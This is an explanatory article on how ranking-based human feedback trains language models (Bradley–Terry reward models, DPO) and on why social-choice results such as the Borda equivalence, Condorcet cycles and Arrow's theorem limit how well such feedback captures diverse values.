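# The Limits of Ranking-Based Human Feedback for Capturing Diverse Values in AI Alignment

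## How do comparisons between answers train a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning, which includes RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result. Preference tuning matters most for prompts where the result can't be checked, such as those involving tone, taste, advice or contested questions. People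 also disagree about the answers to these prompts, and RLHF reduces their disagreement to a single score for each answer.

A user asks a language model, "My brother wants to borrow money from me for the third time. Should I lend it to him?" The model produces two answers. Answer A advises against the loan and suggests a kind way to refuse. Answer B advises lending as much as the user can bear to lose, because the brother is family. Neither answer is a mistake. An annotator, a person who judges model answers for training data, reads both and picks A. This choice is a pairwise comparison, and it is stored in the dataset as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) represents the training data in this form. The triple doesn't record who the annotator was, what her reasons were or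 how much she cared.

Suppose 70% of some population would pick A over B on this prompt. That share is A's win rate, and in practice nobody observes it directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sent 5% of their queries to five labellers to estimate agreement, so most queries presumably got only one person's choice. In such a dataset, a 70:30 split appears only as single votes spread across this prompt and others like it.

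Annotators sometimes rank a longer list instead. A ranking of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield six pairs and nine yield thirty-six. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected such rankings for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Halpern and colleagues note that pipelines often convert rankings into pairs. Some pipelines discard most of these pairs. For the pairwise baseline in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), the researchers generated five answers per prompt, ranked them with an existing scoring model and kept only the top and bottom answers, which form one of ten possible pairs. They describe this practice as tradition in the literature.

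### From labels to a score

The next step is to fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a score. Because human judgement is scarce, the reward model scores the answers that annotators never saw. Their runs used at most 60,000 human labels but two million training episodes.

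Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Writing r(A) for the score of answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. The paper likens it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other.

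Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of

log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

and the fit minimises the total. Say 100 people have judged the loan answers and 70 picked A. If both answers get the same score, the average loss is 0.693. At a gap of 2 in A's favour it is 0.727, which is worse: the wide gap makes the 70 majority choices more probable, but the 30 dissenting choices then cost more than that saves. The minimum, 0.611, lies at a gap of 0.847, the natural logarithm of 70/30. At that gap the formula returns exactly the 70% that went in.

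Only the difference between the two scores affects the predicted win rate, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The scores match the win rates exactly here only because there are two answers. With many answers, often no set of scores reproduces every win rate, and the fitted scores are a compromise that amounts to an old voting rule.

### From a score to a changed model

For the last step it helps to see the language model as a policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training changes the policy so as to maximise

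average score − (1/λ) × KL(new policy, starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one and is zero when the two are identical. The optimisation strength, λ, sets how much the reward counts relative to this penalty, so a larger λ allows the model to move further from the old distribution to get higher scores. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, their model produced gibberish.

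This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(λ × score) / Z

Here Z is the sum of (starting probability × exp(λ × score)) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If we call this policy π\*, the objective equals (log Z − KL(new policy, π\*))/λ. Z does not depend on the new policy, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when the new policy equals π\*.

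In the loan example, suppose the starting model gives A and B with equal probability and A scores 0.847 higher. Under the formula, the trained model gives A 70% of the time when λ = 1, 84% when λ = 2 and 98.6% when λ = 5, even though the votes are the same in all three cases. For summarising text, Ziegler and colleagues used penalties that correspond to λ = 10 and λ ≈ 33, but they also rescaled their scores, so those values do not carry over directly to the example. The formula also describes an ideal that training may not reach. In a test where they could estimate the best achievable score, the model was still clearly below it after two million episodes, though longer training removed most of the shortfall.

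Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same policy without a separate reward model. If the new policy has the form above, an answer's score must equal (1/λ) × log(new probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Subtracting B's score from A's cancels the constant, so the scaled log-ratios can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss, and training adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. With finite data and imperfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF can produce different models. But both use the same labels and the same assumption about choice, and both lack any information that the labels leave out.

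The procedure works very well by the annotators' own standard. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts. Their evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, however, that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and they left open how it performs on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

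### Why comparisons and not ratings

An annotator who gives A a 9 and B a 2 reveals more than one who only chooses A. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can hold more information per label, and an earlier version of their set-up asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They dropped the ratings for practical reasons. Two good labellers would often agree on the order of the answers but give different numbers, so the ratings had to be normalised before they were pooled. If many ratings bunched at 7 and 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training, because labellers adjusted to a model whose answers kept changing.

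Christiano and colleagues had given a similar reason two years earlier. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, though they reported this from experience and gave no figure. They also ran experiments using a simulated judge with access to the true score. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the scores themselves on robot tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on Atari games. The early case for comparisons was therefore about ease, consistency and stable training, and it came from tasks whose goals hardly anybody would dispute, such as making a robot run or a story cheerful.

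Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe numerical ratings as far more expressive than comparisons, but harder for annotators to give, often poorly calibrated and more likely to be inconsistent between annotators. They note that comparisons don't show precisely how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. Some developers do ask annotators to grade the strength of their preference. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, mentions that annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "A far better" to "B far better". He adds that in practice almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

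A comparison records which of two answers a person prefers, but not by how much. Economists call the first kind of information ordinal and the second cardinal. The strength of a person's preference for one answer over another is their preference intensity. Ordinal information stays the same when a rating scale is stretched or squeezed, as long as the order is kept, so annotators who use the numbers differently can still pool their comparisons. Suppose one annotator rates A at 9 and B at 2, while another rates A at 4 and B at 5. Treated as comparisons, these ratings produce a tie, with one vote each way, but A wins by 6.5 to 3.5 if we average them. The averages are right only if a point means the same to both people, and we can't confirm that from the ratings alone.

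### One true score

The scores from the Bradley–Terry fit look cardinal because the gaps between them have definite sizes. Yet the gap of 0.847 was calculated from how many annotators preferred each answer. Inferring a size from that count requires the assumption, spelled out by Halpern and colleagues, that annotators are interchangeable and that each of their choices is a noisy observation of one score they all share. Under that assumption, the frequency of disagreement is evidence about size, because people often confuse two answers that are close in quality and rarely confuse two that are far apart. A 70:30 split therefore points to a smaller gap than a 95:5 split.

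The inference fails without the assumption. In one hypothetical population, everybody mildly prefers refusing the loan but picks B three times in ten out of distraction or a passing mood. In another, 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B. The pooled labels are the same on average, so the scores and the trained model are the same too. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that current techniques model differences among evaluators as noise, and they regard fitting a single reward to a varied group of people as a misspecified problem from the start.

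Annotators can split over two answers for different reasons, which the loss function cannot distinguish. One annotator might skim answer B and mistake it for a refusal, an error that a second reading would catch. Others read carefully but fill a gap in the prompt in different ways. The prompt doesn't say whether the brother repaid the first two loans, and people who assume he did will be more generous than people who assume he did not. A fuller prompt would settle the ambiguity, after which they may well agree. Still others read everything and make the same assumptions about the brother, but disagree because one of them puts duty to family above prudence, and neither a second reading nor a fuller prompt would resolve that disagreement.

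Early researchers knew that not all the noise in people's comparisons came from carelessness. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a labeller comparing summaries must weigh accuracy against coverage and grammar, with no fixed rule for doing so. When members of their own team, who shared an understanding of the task, each picked the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would resolve all the difficulties, and suggested clearer questions, such as asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They also let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote each way, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. That is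 sensible for judging a robot's gait, but in the loan example, "I can't compare these" might be somebody's considered view.

The idea that a single number can stand for what people want is much older than RLHF. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace it through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's 1931 essay on probability, and observe that reinforcement learning inherited its guarantees from problems with one fixed, well-defined reward. Its usual formal support is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising a single utility function. Among other things, the person must be able to compare any two options and must not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the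 axioms hold in RLHF. That may be too harsh for many everyday prompts, but even where the axioms hold, the theorem gives one utility function per person and doesn't show how to merge the functions of people who want different things.

When annotators mostly want the same thing, treating them as interchangeable does little harm, and more labels help because random mistakes average out. But in the loan example, more labels would only make the estimate of the 0.847 gap more precise, and 30% of the population would still prefer the other answer.

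## Which answer wins when annotators disagree?

When annotators compare only two answers, the one that most of them prefer gets the higher score. With three or more answers, the majority's favorite may not score highest. Suppose the model writes a third reply to the user whose brother wants money. Answer A advises against the loan, B advises lending only what the user can afford to lose, and the new answer, C, advises lending the whole sum. Three annotators want the user to lend as little as possible, so they rank the answers A, B, C. Two others care most about family. They rank B first because it also protects the user, C second, and A last.

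Suppose five annotators compare answers A, B and C. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five votes to none. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it wins a majority against every rival. But if many annotators judge every pair in these proportions, fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score.

| Answer | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
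|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the other answers. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose voting rule gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it. Here B gets seven points, A six and C two, and dividing by ten (five voters times two rivals) gives the scores in the table. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of votes with colours. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue, so red wins on points although most people prefer blue, an outcome the paper describes as counterintuitive.

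### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The match between the last two columns holds in general. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that for any two answers x and y,

fitted score of x > fitted score of y if and only if Borda(x) > Borda(y)

The proof is short. At the scores that minimise the loss, nudging A's score up or down can't reduce the loss any further, so the derivative with respect to A's score is zero. Written out, that condition is

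sum over A's rivals of (predicted win rate − actual win rate) = 0

The fit can therefore get individual win rates wrong, as long as the errors for each answer cancel. In the example, the fitted scores predict that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. The true rate is 60% in both cases, which is also the average of the two predictions. The scores predict that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true rates are 40% and 100%, and both pairs average 70%.

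The last step is to show that answers with higher average win rates get higher scores. If each answer also has a match against itself, which always ends in a tie, then all the answers face the same list of opponents. This match adds half a win to both the predicted and actual totals, so they remain equal. Against a fixed list of opponents, an answer's predicted total rises whenever its score rises, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

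The Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A, even though A narrowly beats B in the comparisons, because it gives each answer a single score. B's unanimous win over C pushes B's score far above C's, while A's narrower win over C raises A's score by less. No three scores can put B far above C and A only slightly above C while also keeping A above B.

This mathematics is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and both papers assumed that the outcomes really came from one score per competitor. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought it to RLHF and widened its reach. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but that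 the reward model doesn't see, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she had in mind. Whatever the hidden context is, the fit averages over it by the Borda rule. (Their own remedy is to learn a spread of scores for each answer.)

The theorem assumes an ideal case with unlimited data, where the fit uses the true win rate for every pair and each answer can take any score, independently of the others. It also requires that a best fit exist. If the two family-minded annotators had also ranked C last, C would have lost every comparison, and lowering its score would always have reduced the loss further, so there would have been no best fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee a solution by adding a small penalty on scores far from zero, and they show that this preserves the Borda order.

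They also checked the result on simulated data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's benefit from an option equalled the number. At 0.8 and above, half the people got twice the number and half got nothing. The average benefit kept rising through 0.8, but the Borda score dropped there from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The learned scores stayed close to the Borda scores.

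A real reward model is further from the ideal. Most pairs have a single vote, and the model can't score each answer independently because the same parameters produce all the scores. Suppose a very simple reward model multiplies an answer's length by one learned number, and every annotator ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. The best fit rewards length, since that gets two of the three pairs right, so it scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word answer that everyone prefers. An unrestricted fit could never do this, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

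Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such failures are possible for reward models that take a weighted sum of fixed features, whichever of the usual loss functions the developer picks. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure occurs for some population and some set of answers, but they don't establish how often it occurs in trained systems. The Borda theorem is best read as describing the target of the usual loss function, which the actual reward model only approximates.

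Further training then shifts the model towards higher-scoring answers. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, the formula for the ideal trained policy gives B 51%, A 38% and C 11% at an optimisation strength of λ = 1. At λ = 5, B gets 82% and A gets nearly all the rest. No value of λ puts A ahead, because λ only scales the gaps between scores. DPO doesn't help either, because it uses the same loss. Under the same ideal conditions, it raises the probability of answers in Borda order.

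### When the majority label comes first

Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent alignment projects have collected several votes on each pair and kept only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. If the dissenting votes are mistakes, this cleans the data.

Cleaning the data changes the winner in the loan example. In the cleaned data, A beats B and C every time, and B beats C every time. The average win rates are now 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the fit puts A first. The Borda theorem still applies, but to the altered win rates. Averaging ones and zeros ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by majority vote, which is the Copeland rule, set out by Arthur Copeland in 1951. A wins two majority contests, B wins one and C wins none.

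The two pipelines use the same annotators, answers and loss function, but one trains the model to advise a limited loan and the other trains it to advise a refusal. The difference comes from a preprocessing step that a developer might not document. Cleaning also discards the size of each majority, so a 60:40 split and a unanimous vote produce identical labels. Because A never loses a comparison after cleaning, only the penalty on large scores keeps its score from growing indefinitely.

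Pairwise labels limit which other voting rules a developer could switch to. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits the vote one to one. The same would happen if they ranked the answers A, B, C and C, B, A. But A is nobody's first choice in the first case and one annotator's first choice in the second, so no procedure that uses only win rates can count first choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in a ranking, only Borda and its rescalings can work from win rates alone. Copeland, which doesn't use positions, can too.

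Ge and colleagues based their fix for the unanimity failure on Copeland. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a rule that fills a ranking from the top. Each place goes to the remaining answer with the highest Copeland score, among those that some setting of the reward model's parameters could put there. The rule also forbids placing an answer above one that everyone prefers to it, so it provably respects unanimous preferences. However, it works on a fixed list of candidates, and a language model can produce any number of answers.

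### Which other answers are in the comparison?

Nobody in the example prefers C to B, so C can't win, but including it in the data makes B win instead of A. If the developer deletes C, A beats B by 60:40 and scores 0.405 higher.

The winner also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for answers sampled from a model that may produce some far more often than others, so the Borda average weights each opponent by its frequency. In the loan example, B comes first when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers, and A comes first when C makes up less, however the rest are split between A and B. The same annotators, with the same opinions, can therefore produce either result depending on how often the starting model produces C.

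Paraphrases have the same effect. Suppose the model generates four versions of B that differ by a word or two, along with one A and one C. A's Borda score is still 0.6, since it beats everything 60:40. Each version of B loses to A, beats C and ties with the other three, for an average of 0.58. A now wins, although B would have won if it had appeared only once. Halpern and colleagues expect such duplication to be common, because a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few underlying replies, and the number of variants of each is weak evidence of what people want.

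The property missing here is what voting theorists call independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of one option never changes whether some other option wins. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) illustrate a failure of this property with a group choosing a restaurant by counting first choices. The Chinese restaurant has 52% support until someone lists its two floors separately. Each floor then gets 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. They add that Borda "badly violates" independence of clones, and that near-identical chatbot answers may be quite common.

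In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapted the idea to reward models. Their test requires that when an answer very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal scores and the other scores barely change. Formally, for any tolerance δ there must be a distance ε such that, if the new answer is within ε of an old one, their scores differ by at most δ and no existing score changes by more than δ. They prove that the standard fit fails this test even with perfectly accurate win rates.

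Their fix gives each answer a weight. Imagine every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. The weight of an answer, w, is the share of that space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. If x and y stand for answers in the data and P is the Bradley–Terry probability, the new loss is

− Σ w(x) w(y) × (actual win rate of x over y) × log P(x preferred to y) + penalty

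Here the sum runs over pairs of answers, and the weights also apply to the penalty on large scores. Four versions of B share one region, so together they count about as much as a single B would. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit passes their test, provided no annotator's opinion changes abruptly between neighbouring answers. The fitted order follows a weighted Borda score, and when the answers are evenly spread, the method reduces to the usual one.

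They tried both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. Under the weighted fit, the averages for all three topics hardly changed. The researchers say they chose this case to show the problem. It involved no human judges, and they say that ordinary descriptions of Paris might not fall into such separate groups. It is still unknown how often near-duplicates distort real preference data.

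The weights also depend on the choice of distance measure. Procaccia and colleagues measured distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts, and different embeddings can give different distances between the same answers. A measure might place the loan answers on a line, with A at 0 and C at 1. If B sits at 0.5, halfway between refusing and lending everything, C's weight is 0.25 and B wins. If B sits at 0.8, because both B and C tell the user to lend, C's weight is 0.1 and A wins. Both placements seem defensible. The weighting protects the result against accidental repetition, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar, and that decision can change which answer wins.

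All of this also applies to ranking whole models, since, as Procaccia and colleagues note, the options in a vote can be the language models that wrote the answers. A leaderboard that collects users' votes between pairs of models and fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model aggregates opinion in the same way. If every model meets the same mix of opponents, the leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate against that mix. The model in first place may have earned its rank by beating weak models by wide margins, and it could lose a direct vote against the model in second. A developer who enters several near-identical versions of a model changes the mix of opponents, which changes every model's average win rate.

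### Compromise or blandness?

In the loan example, the Borda rule picks B even though three people in five would choose A over B. The other two rank A last, while B is everybody's first or second choice, so a company that has to give one answer to millions of users might reasonably want B. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring wide acceptability over strong support, so that it tends to select an answer no group strongly objects to.

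The rule also gives everyone equal weight. An answer's Borda score equals the average, across people, of the share of other answers that each person ranks below it. Three people rank one of B's two rivals below it and two people rank both below it, so B's score in the table is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.7. Each person contributes between 0 and 1, so nobody gains influence by caring more. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as good or bad depending on the setting. It can give too little weight to a minority with a great deal at stake, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

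Letting C influence the choice between A and B can be defended, because Borda uses positions in a ranking as a rough measure of strength of feeling. The two family-minded annotators put C between B and A, which suggests that they dislike A a good deal, whereas the other three put B directly below A. But this evidence depends on which other answers are ranked. Suppose C is replaced with D, a curt refusal that the same three annotators rank between A and B and the family-minded two rank last. A now scores 0.8 and B 0.4, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

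Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average benefit if people's departures from the average opinion follow the same random pattern for every answer. This condition is idealised, but it might be roughly true when annotators judge which of several summaries reads better. It isn't true of the loan, where people disagree sharply about A and hardly at all about B.

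The complaint against Borda is that an answer with broad but mild approval can beat one that many people love. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. 60% of people value the first at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value the second at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values the third at 2. The first answer beats each of the others 60:40, and its average benefit is 6, against 2.8 for the second. The second still has the higher Borda score, 0.65 to 0.6, because it beats the third 90:10. Some users may welcome a cautious middle option when they ask about family money, but favoring inoffensive answers is probably a defect when they ask for a poem or a joke.

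No alternative rule is neutral either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which each option wins under a different well-known method. C wins under Borda. A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. B wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority when majorities conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable demand. Every reasonable rule also sometimes lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences.

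Developers can make the choice deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank the answers to each prompt and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training any reward model on them. The developer would then have to say whether B should beat A, and why.

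## Can a population's preferences be put in a single order?

A jury that ranks the answers to a prompt may have no collective ranking, even if every member has a clear one. The loan question can illustrate this with a new population. As before, answer A advises refusing, B advises lending what the user can afford to lose, and C advises lending the whole sum.

| Share of people | Ranking | Reason |
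|---|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C | Lend as little as possible |
| 40% | B, C, A | Help family, safely if possible |
| 25% | C, A, B | Help fully or not at all, and preferably help |
| 5% | A, C, B | Help fully or not at all, and preferably don't |

Everyone except the 40% ranks A above B, so A beats B by 60–40. B beats C by 70–30, and C beats A by 65–35. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It can arise even when no individual's ranking is circular, because a different majority decides each contest.

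No set of scores can represent the cycle. A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which would make A's score higher than itself. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) note that a model with one reward per answer cannot capture such cycles.

The Bradley–Terry model can still be fitted to these preferences. The Borda scores are 0.55 for B and 0.475 each for A and C, so the fitted scores put B 0.2 ahead of the other two, which tie. They predict that B beats A 55% of the time, but it actually does so 40% of the time. They also predict an even split between A and C, but C wins 65% of the time. The average loss is 0.690, compared with 0.693 if all three answers had the same score and 0.644 if the three win rates were stored separately, so the scores capture almost nothing of what people said. Strong optimisation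 still acts on these scores. At λ = 20, if the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, the ideal trained policy gives B about 97% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

B is a defensible choice. Its one defeat is the narrowest of the three, so the ranked pairs rule also puts it first. But if a developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, each answer wins one contest and loses one. All three scores are then equal, and training doesn't change the model's answers to this prompt.

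### How often do cycles occur?

The cycle in the example depends on the 30% of people who rank B, the middle option, last. If nobody ranked B last, anyone who preferred A to B would also prefer A to C. A majority for A over B would then guarantee a majority for A over C, so there would be no cycle. Many people probably do judge loans this way, liking an answer less the further it is from the amount they have in mind. Cycles are easier to imagine when answers differ in several respects at once, such as tone, length and advice.

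If every ranking of three options is equally likely and the population is large, majority preferences form a cycle about 9% of the time. Voting theorists use this figure as a standard benchmark, but it doesn't estimate how often cycles occur in preference data, because real opinions aren't random. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) writes that preferences pooled across diverse annotators are systematically circular, but gives no rate. The paper cites Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, but those were about individuals' preferences. Whether individuals have circular preferences is an old dispute, but a population can have a cycle even if none of its members do.

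Measuring the rate of cycles takes more votes per pair than most datasets have. Telling a 60:40 split from an even one requires roughly a hundred votes on the pair, and a cycle involves three pairs on the same prompt. Small samples also produce cycles by chance. If opinion is evenly split on all three pairs and a separate panel of five people judges each, each majority is effectively a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such prompts would show one.

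### What does Arrow's theorem rule out?

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and return one collective ranking. It sets these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
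- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions, meaning that one person's preference between any two options always prevails. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the last condition, but it can produce a cycle, as the loan example shows.

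Borda breaks the independence condition. In the earlier example with five annotators, replacing the third answer was enough to move A ahead of B. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow is that a rule can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only by weakening this condition, so that other options can affect the order of A and B.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) draws much stronger conclusions, arguing from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through RLHF while respecting democratic norms, that is, treating all users and annotators the same. The theorem doesn't establish this, because Borda and many other rules give every annotator equal weight and have no dictator. Each of these rules gives up one of Arrow's conditions, so a developer has to decide which condition matters least.

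Mishra illustrates the difficulty with a population in which 30% rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. These rankings form a Condorcet cycle. Output 2 wins on first choices, but output 1 wins if the output with the fewest first choices is eliminated and its votes transfer. The paper mistakenly swaps these two winners. Mishra advises developers to publish the voting rule they use, and that advice requires only that reasonable rules can disagree.

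The paper's claim that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible" rests on a different theorem, by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can simultaneously work for all possible preferences, respect unanimity and give at least two people the final say over some private matter. The conflict arises when people care about one another's private choices. In Sen's original example, two people each have views on whether the other should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. If users care only about the answers they get themselves, a model can give them different answers without this conflict, so the theorem is less of a problem for a model that can tailor its answers than for one that must give everybody the same answer.

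Arrow's theorem applies only partly to RLHF. Gârbacea notes that it concerns rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF produces continuous scores by a probabilistic method, and uses it as motivation, not as proof. But a reward model's scores do put answers in an order. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, fitting the reward model is a ranking rule of the kind Arrow studied, so the theorem applies. In practice, the order also depends on which pairs the developer sampled, which has no counterpart in Arrow's set-up. The trained language model outputs a probability distribution over answers, which doesn't have to represent a ranking.

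### When everyone agrees and the score does not

The earlier reward model, which could only count words, ranked a 200-word answer above a 100-word one that everyone preferred, because its formula was too simple to represent what the annotators wanted. The same failure can occur when the formula can represent each annotator's preferences but the annotators disagree.

Imagine a reward model that scores advice about the loan with the formula

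score = u × (loan in thousands of dollars) + v × (number of practical tips)

Training sets the weights u and v. Among the annotators, 70% prefer larger loans and 30% prefer smaller ones. They all like practical tips, and each cares as much about one tip as about a $1,000 difference in loan size.

A thousand annotators compare a plain refusal with a $1,000 loan, and 700 choose the loan. Another thousand compare the refusal with a $2,000 loan plus one tip, and again 700 choose the loan, because one tip isn't enough to win over the people who dislike large loans. To match these results, the fitted score for the loan must exceed the score for the refusal by 0.847 in both comparisons. If u is the value of each $1,000 lent and v is the value of one tip, the first comparison gives u = 0.847 and the second gives 2u + v = 0.847. So v must be −0.847, as if people disliked tips.

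Now ten annotators compare the plain refusal with a refusal that includes a tip, and all ten prefer the one with the tip. The best fit moves v only to −0.69, so the preferred refusal still gets the lower score. It would take about 74 such labels to give the two refusals equal scores.

The mistake comes from how votes record disagreement. The 70% like the second loan far more than the first, but a vote counts the same however strong the preference behind it, so the split stays at 70:30. The formula can account for that only by counting the tip against the answer. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the effect to a finite budget. On a disputed pair, a wide score gap in either direction adds a lot of loss, so disputes limit how large the weights can grow. How the fit uses this budget depends most on the most common comparisons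 and those between very different answers, so it can fail to respect a unanimous preference between two similar answers.

The same failure can occur without uneven data. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in which every annotator ranks every answer and a weighted sum of known features exactly describes each annotator's preferences. There are three answers and a near copy of each. Two groups rank the originals in opposite orders, but everyone prefers one of the copies to its original. The best-fitting weighted sum is driven by the groups' disagreement over the originals and ranks that pair backwards. Training on majority labels doesn't help, because any linear rule that uses only which answer the majority prefers in each pair can also contradict a unanimous preference.

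Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including those whose score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. In each proof, they fix the model first and then construct a set of answers on which it fails. For a polynomial of degree 10, the set contains 112 answers. A larger model could fit those answers correctly, but it would fail on some larger set. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the result extends to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

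How much this matters for real systems is uncertain. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features along with the final scoring layer instead of holding them fixed. In the proofs, the two misordered answers are nearly identical, so swapping them would do little harm. Hollender and Kraiczy also acknowledge that complete agreement is rare when many people judge a pair, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The failure is still worth knowing about because unanimity is a weak requirement, which every standard voting rule meets when it can return any ranking.

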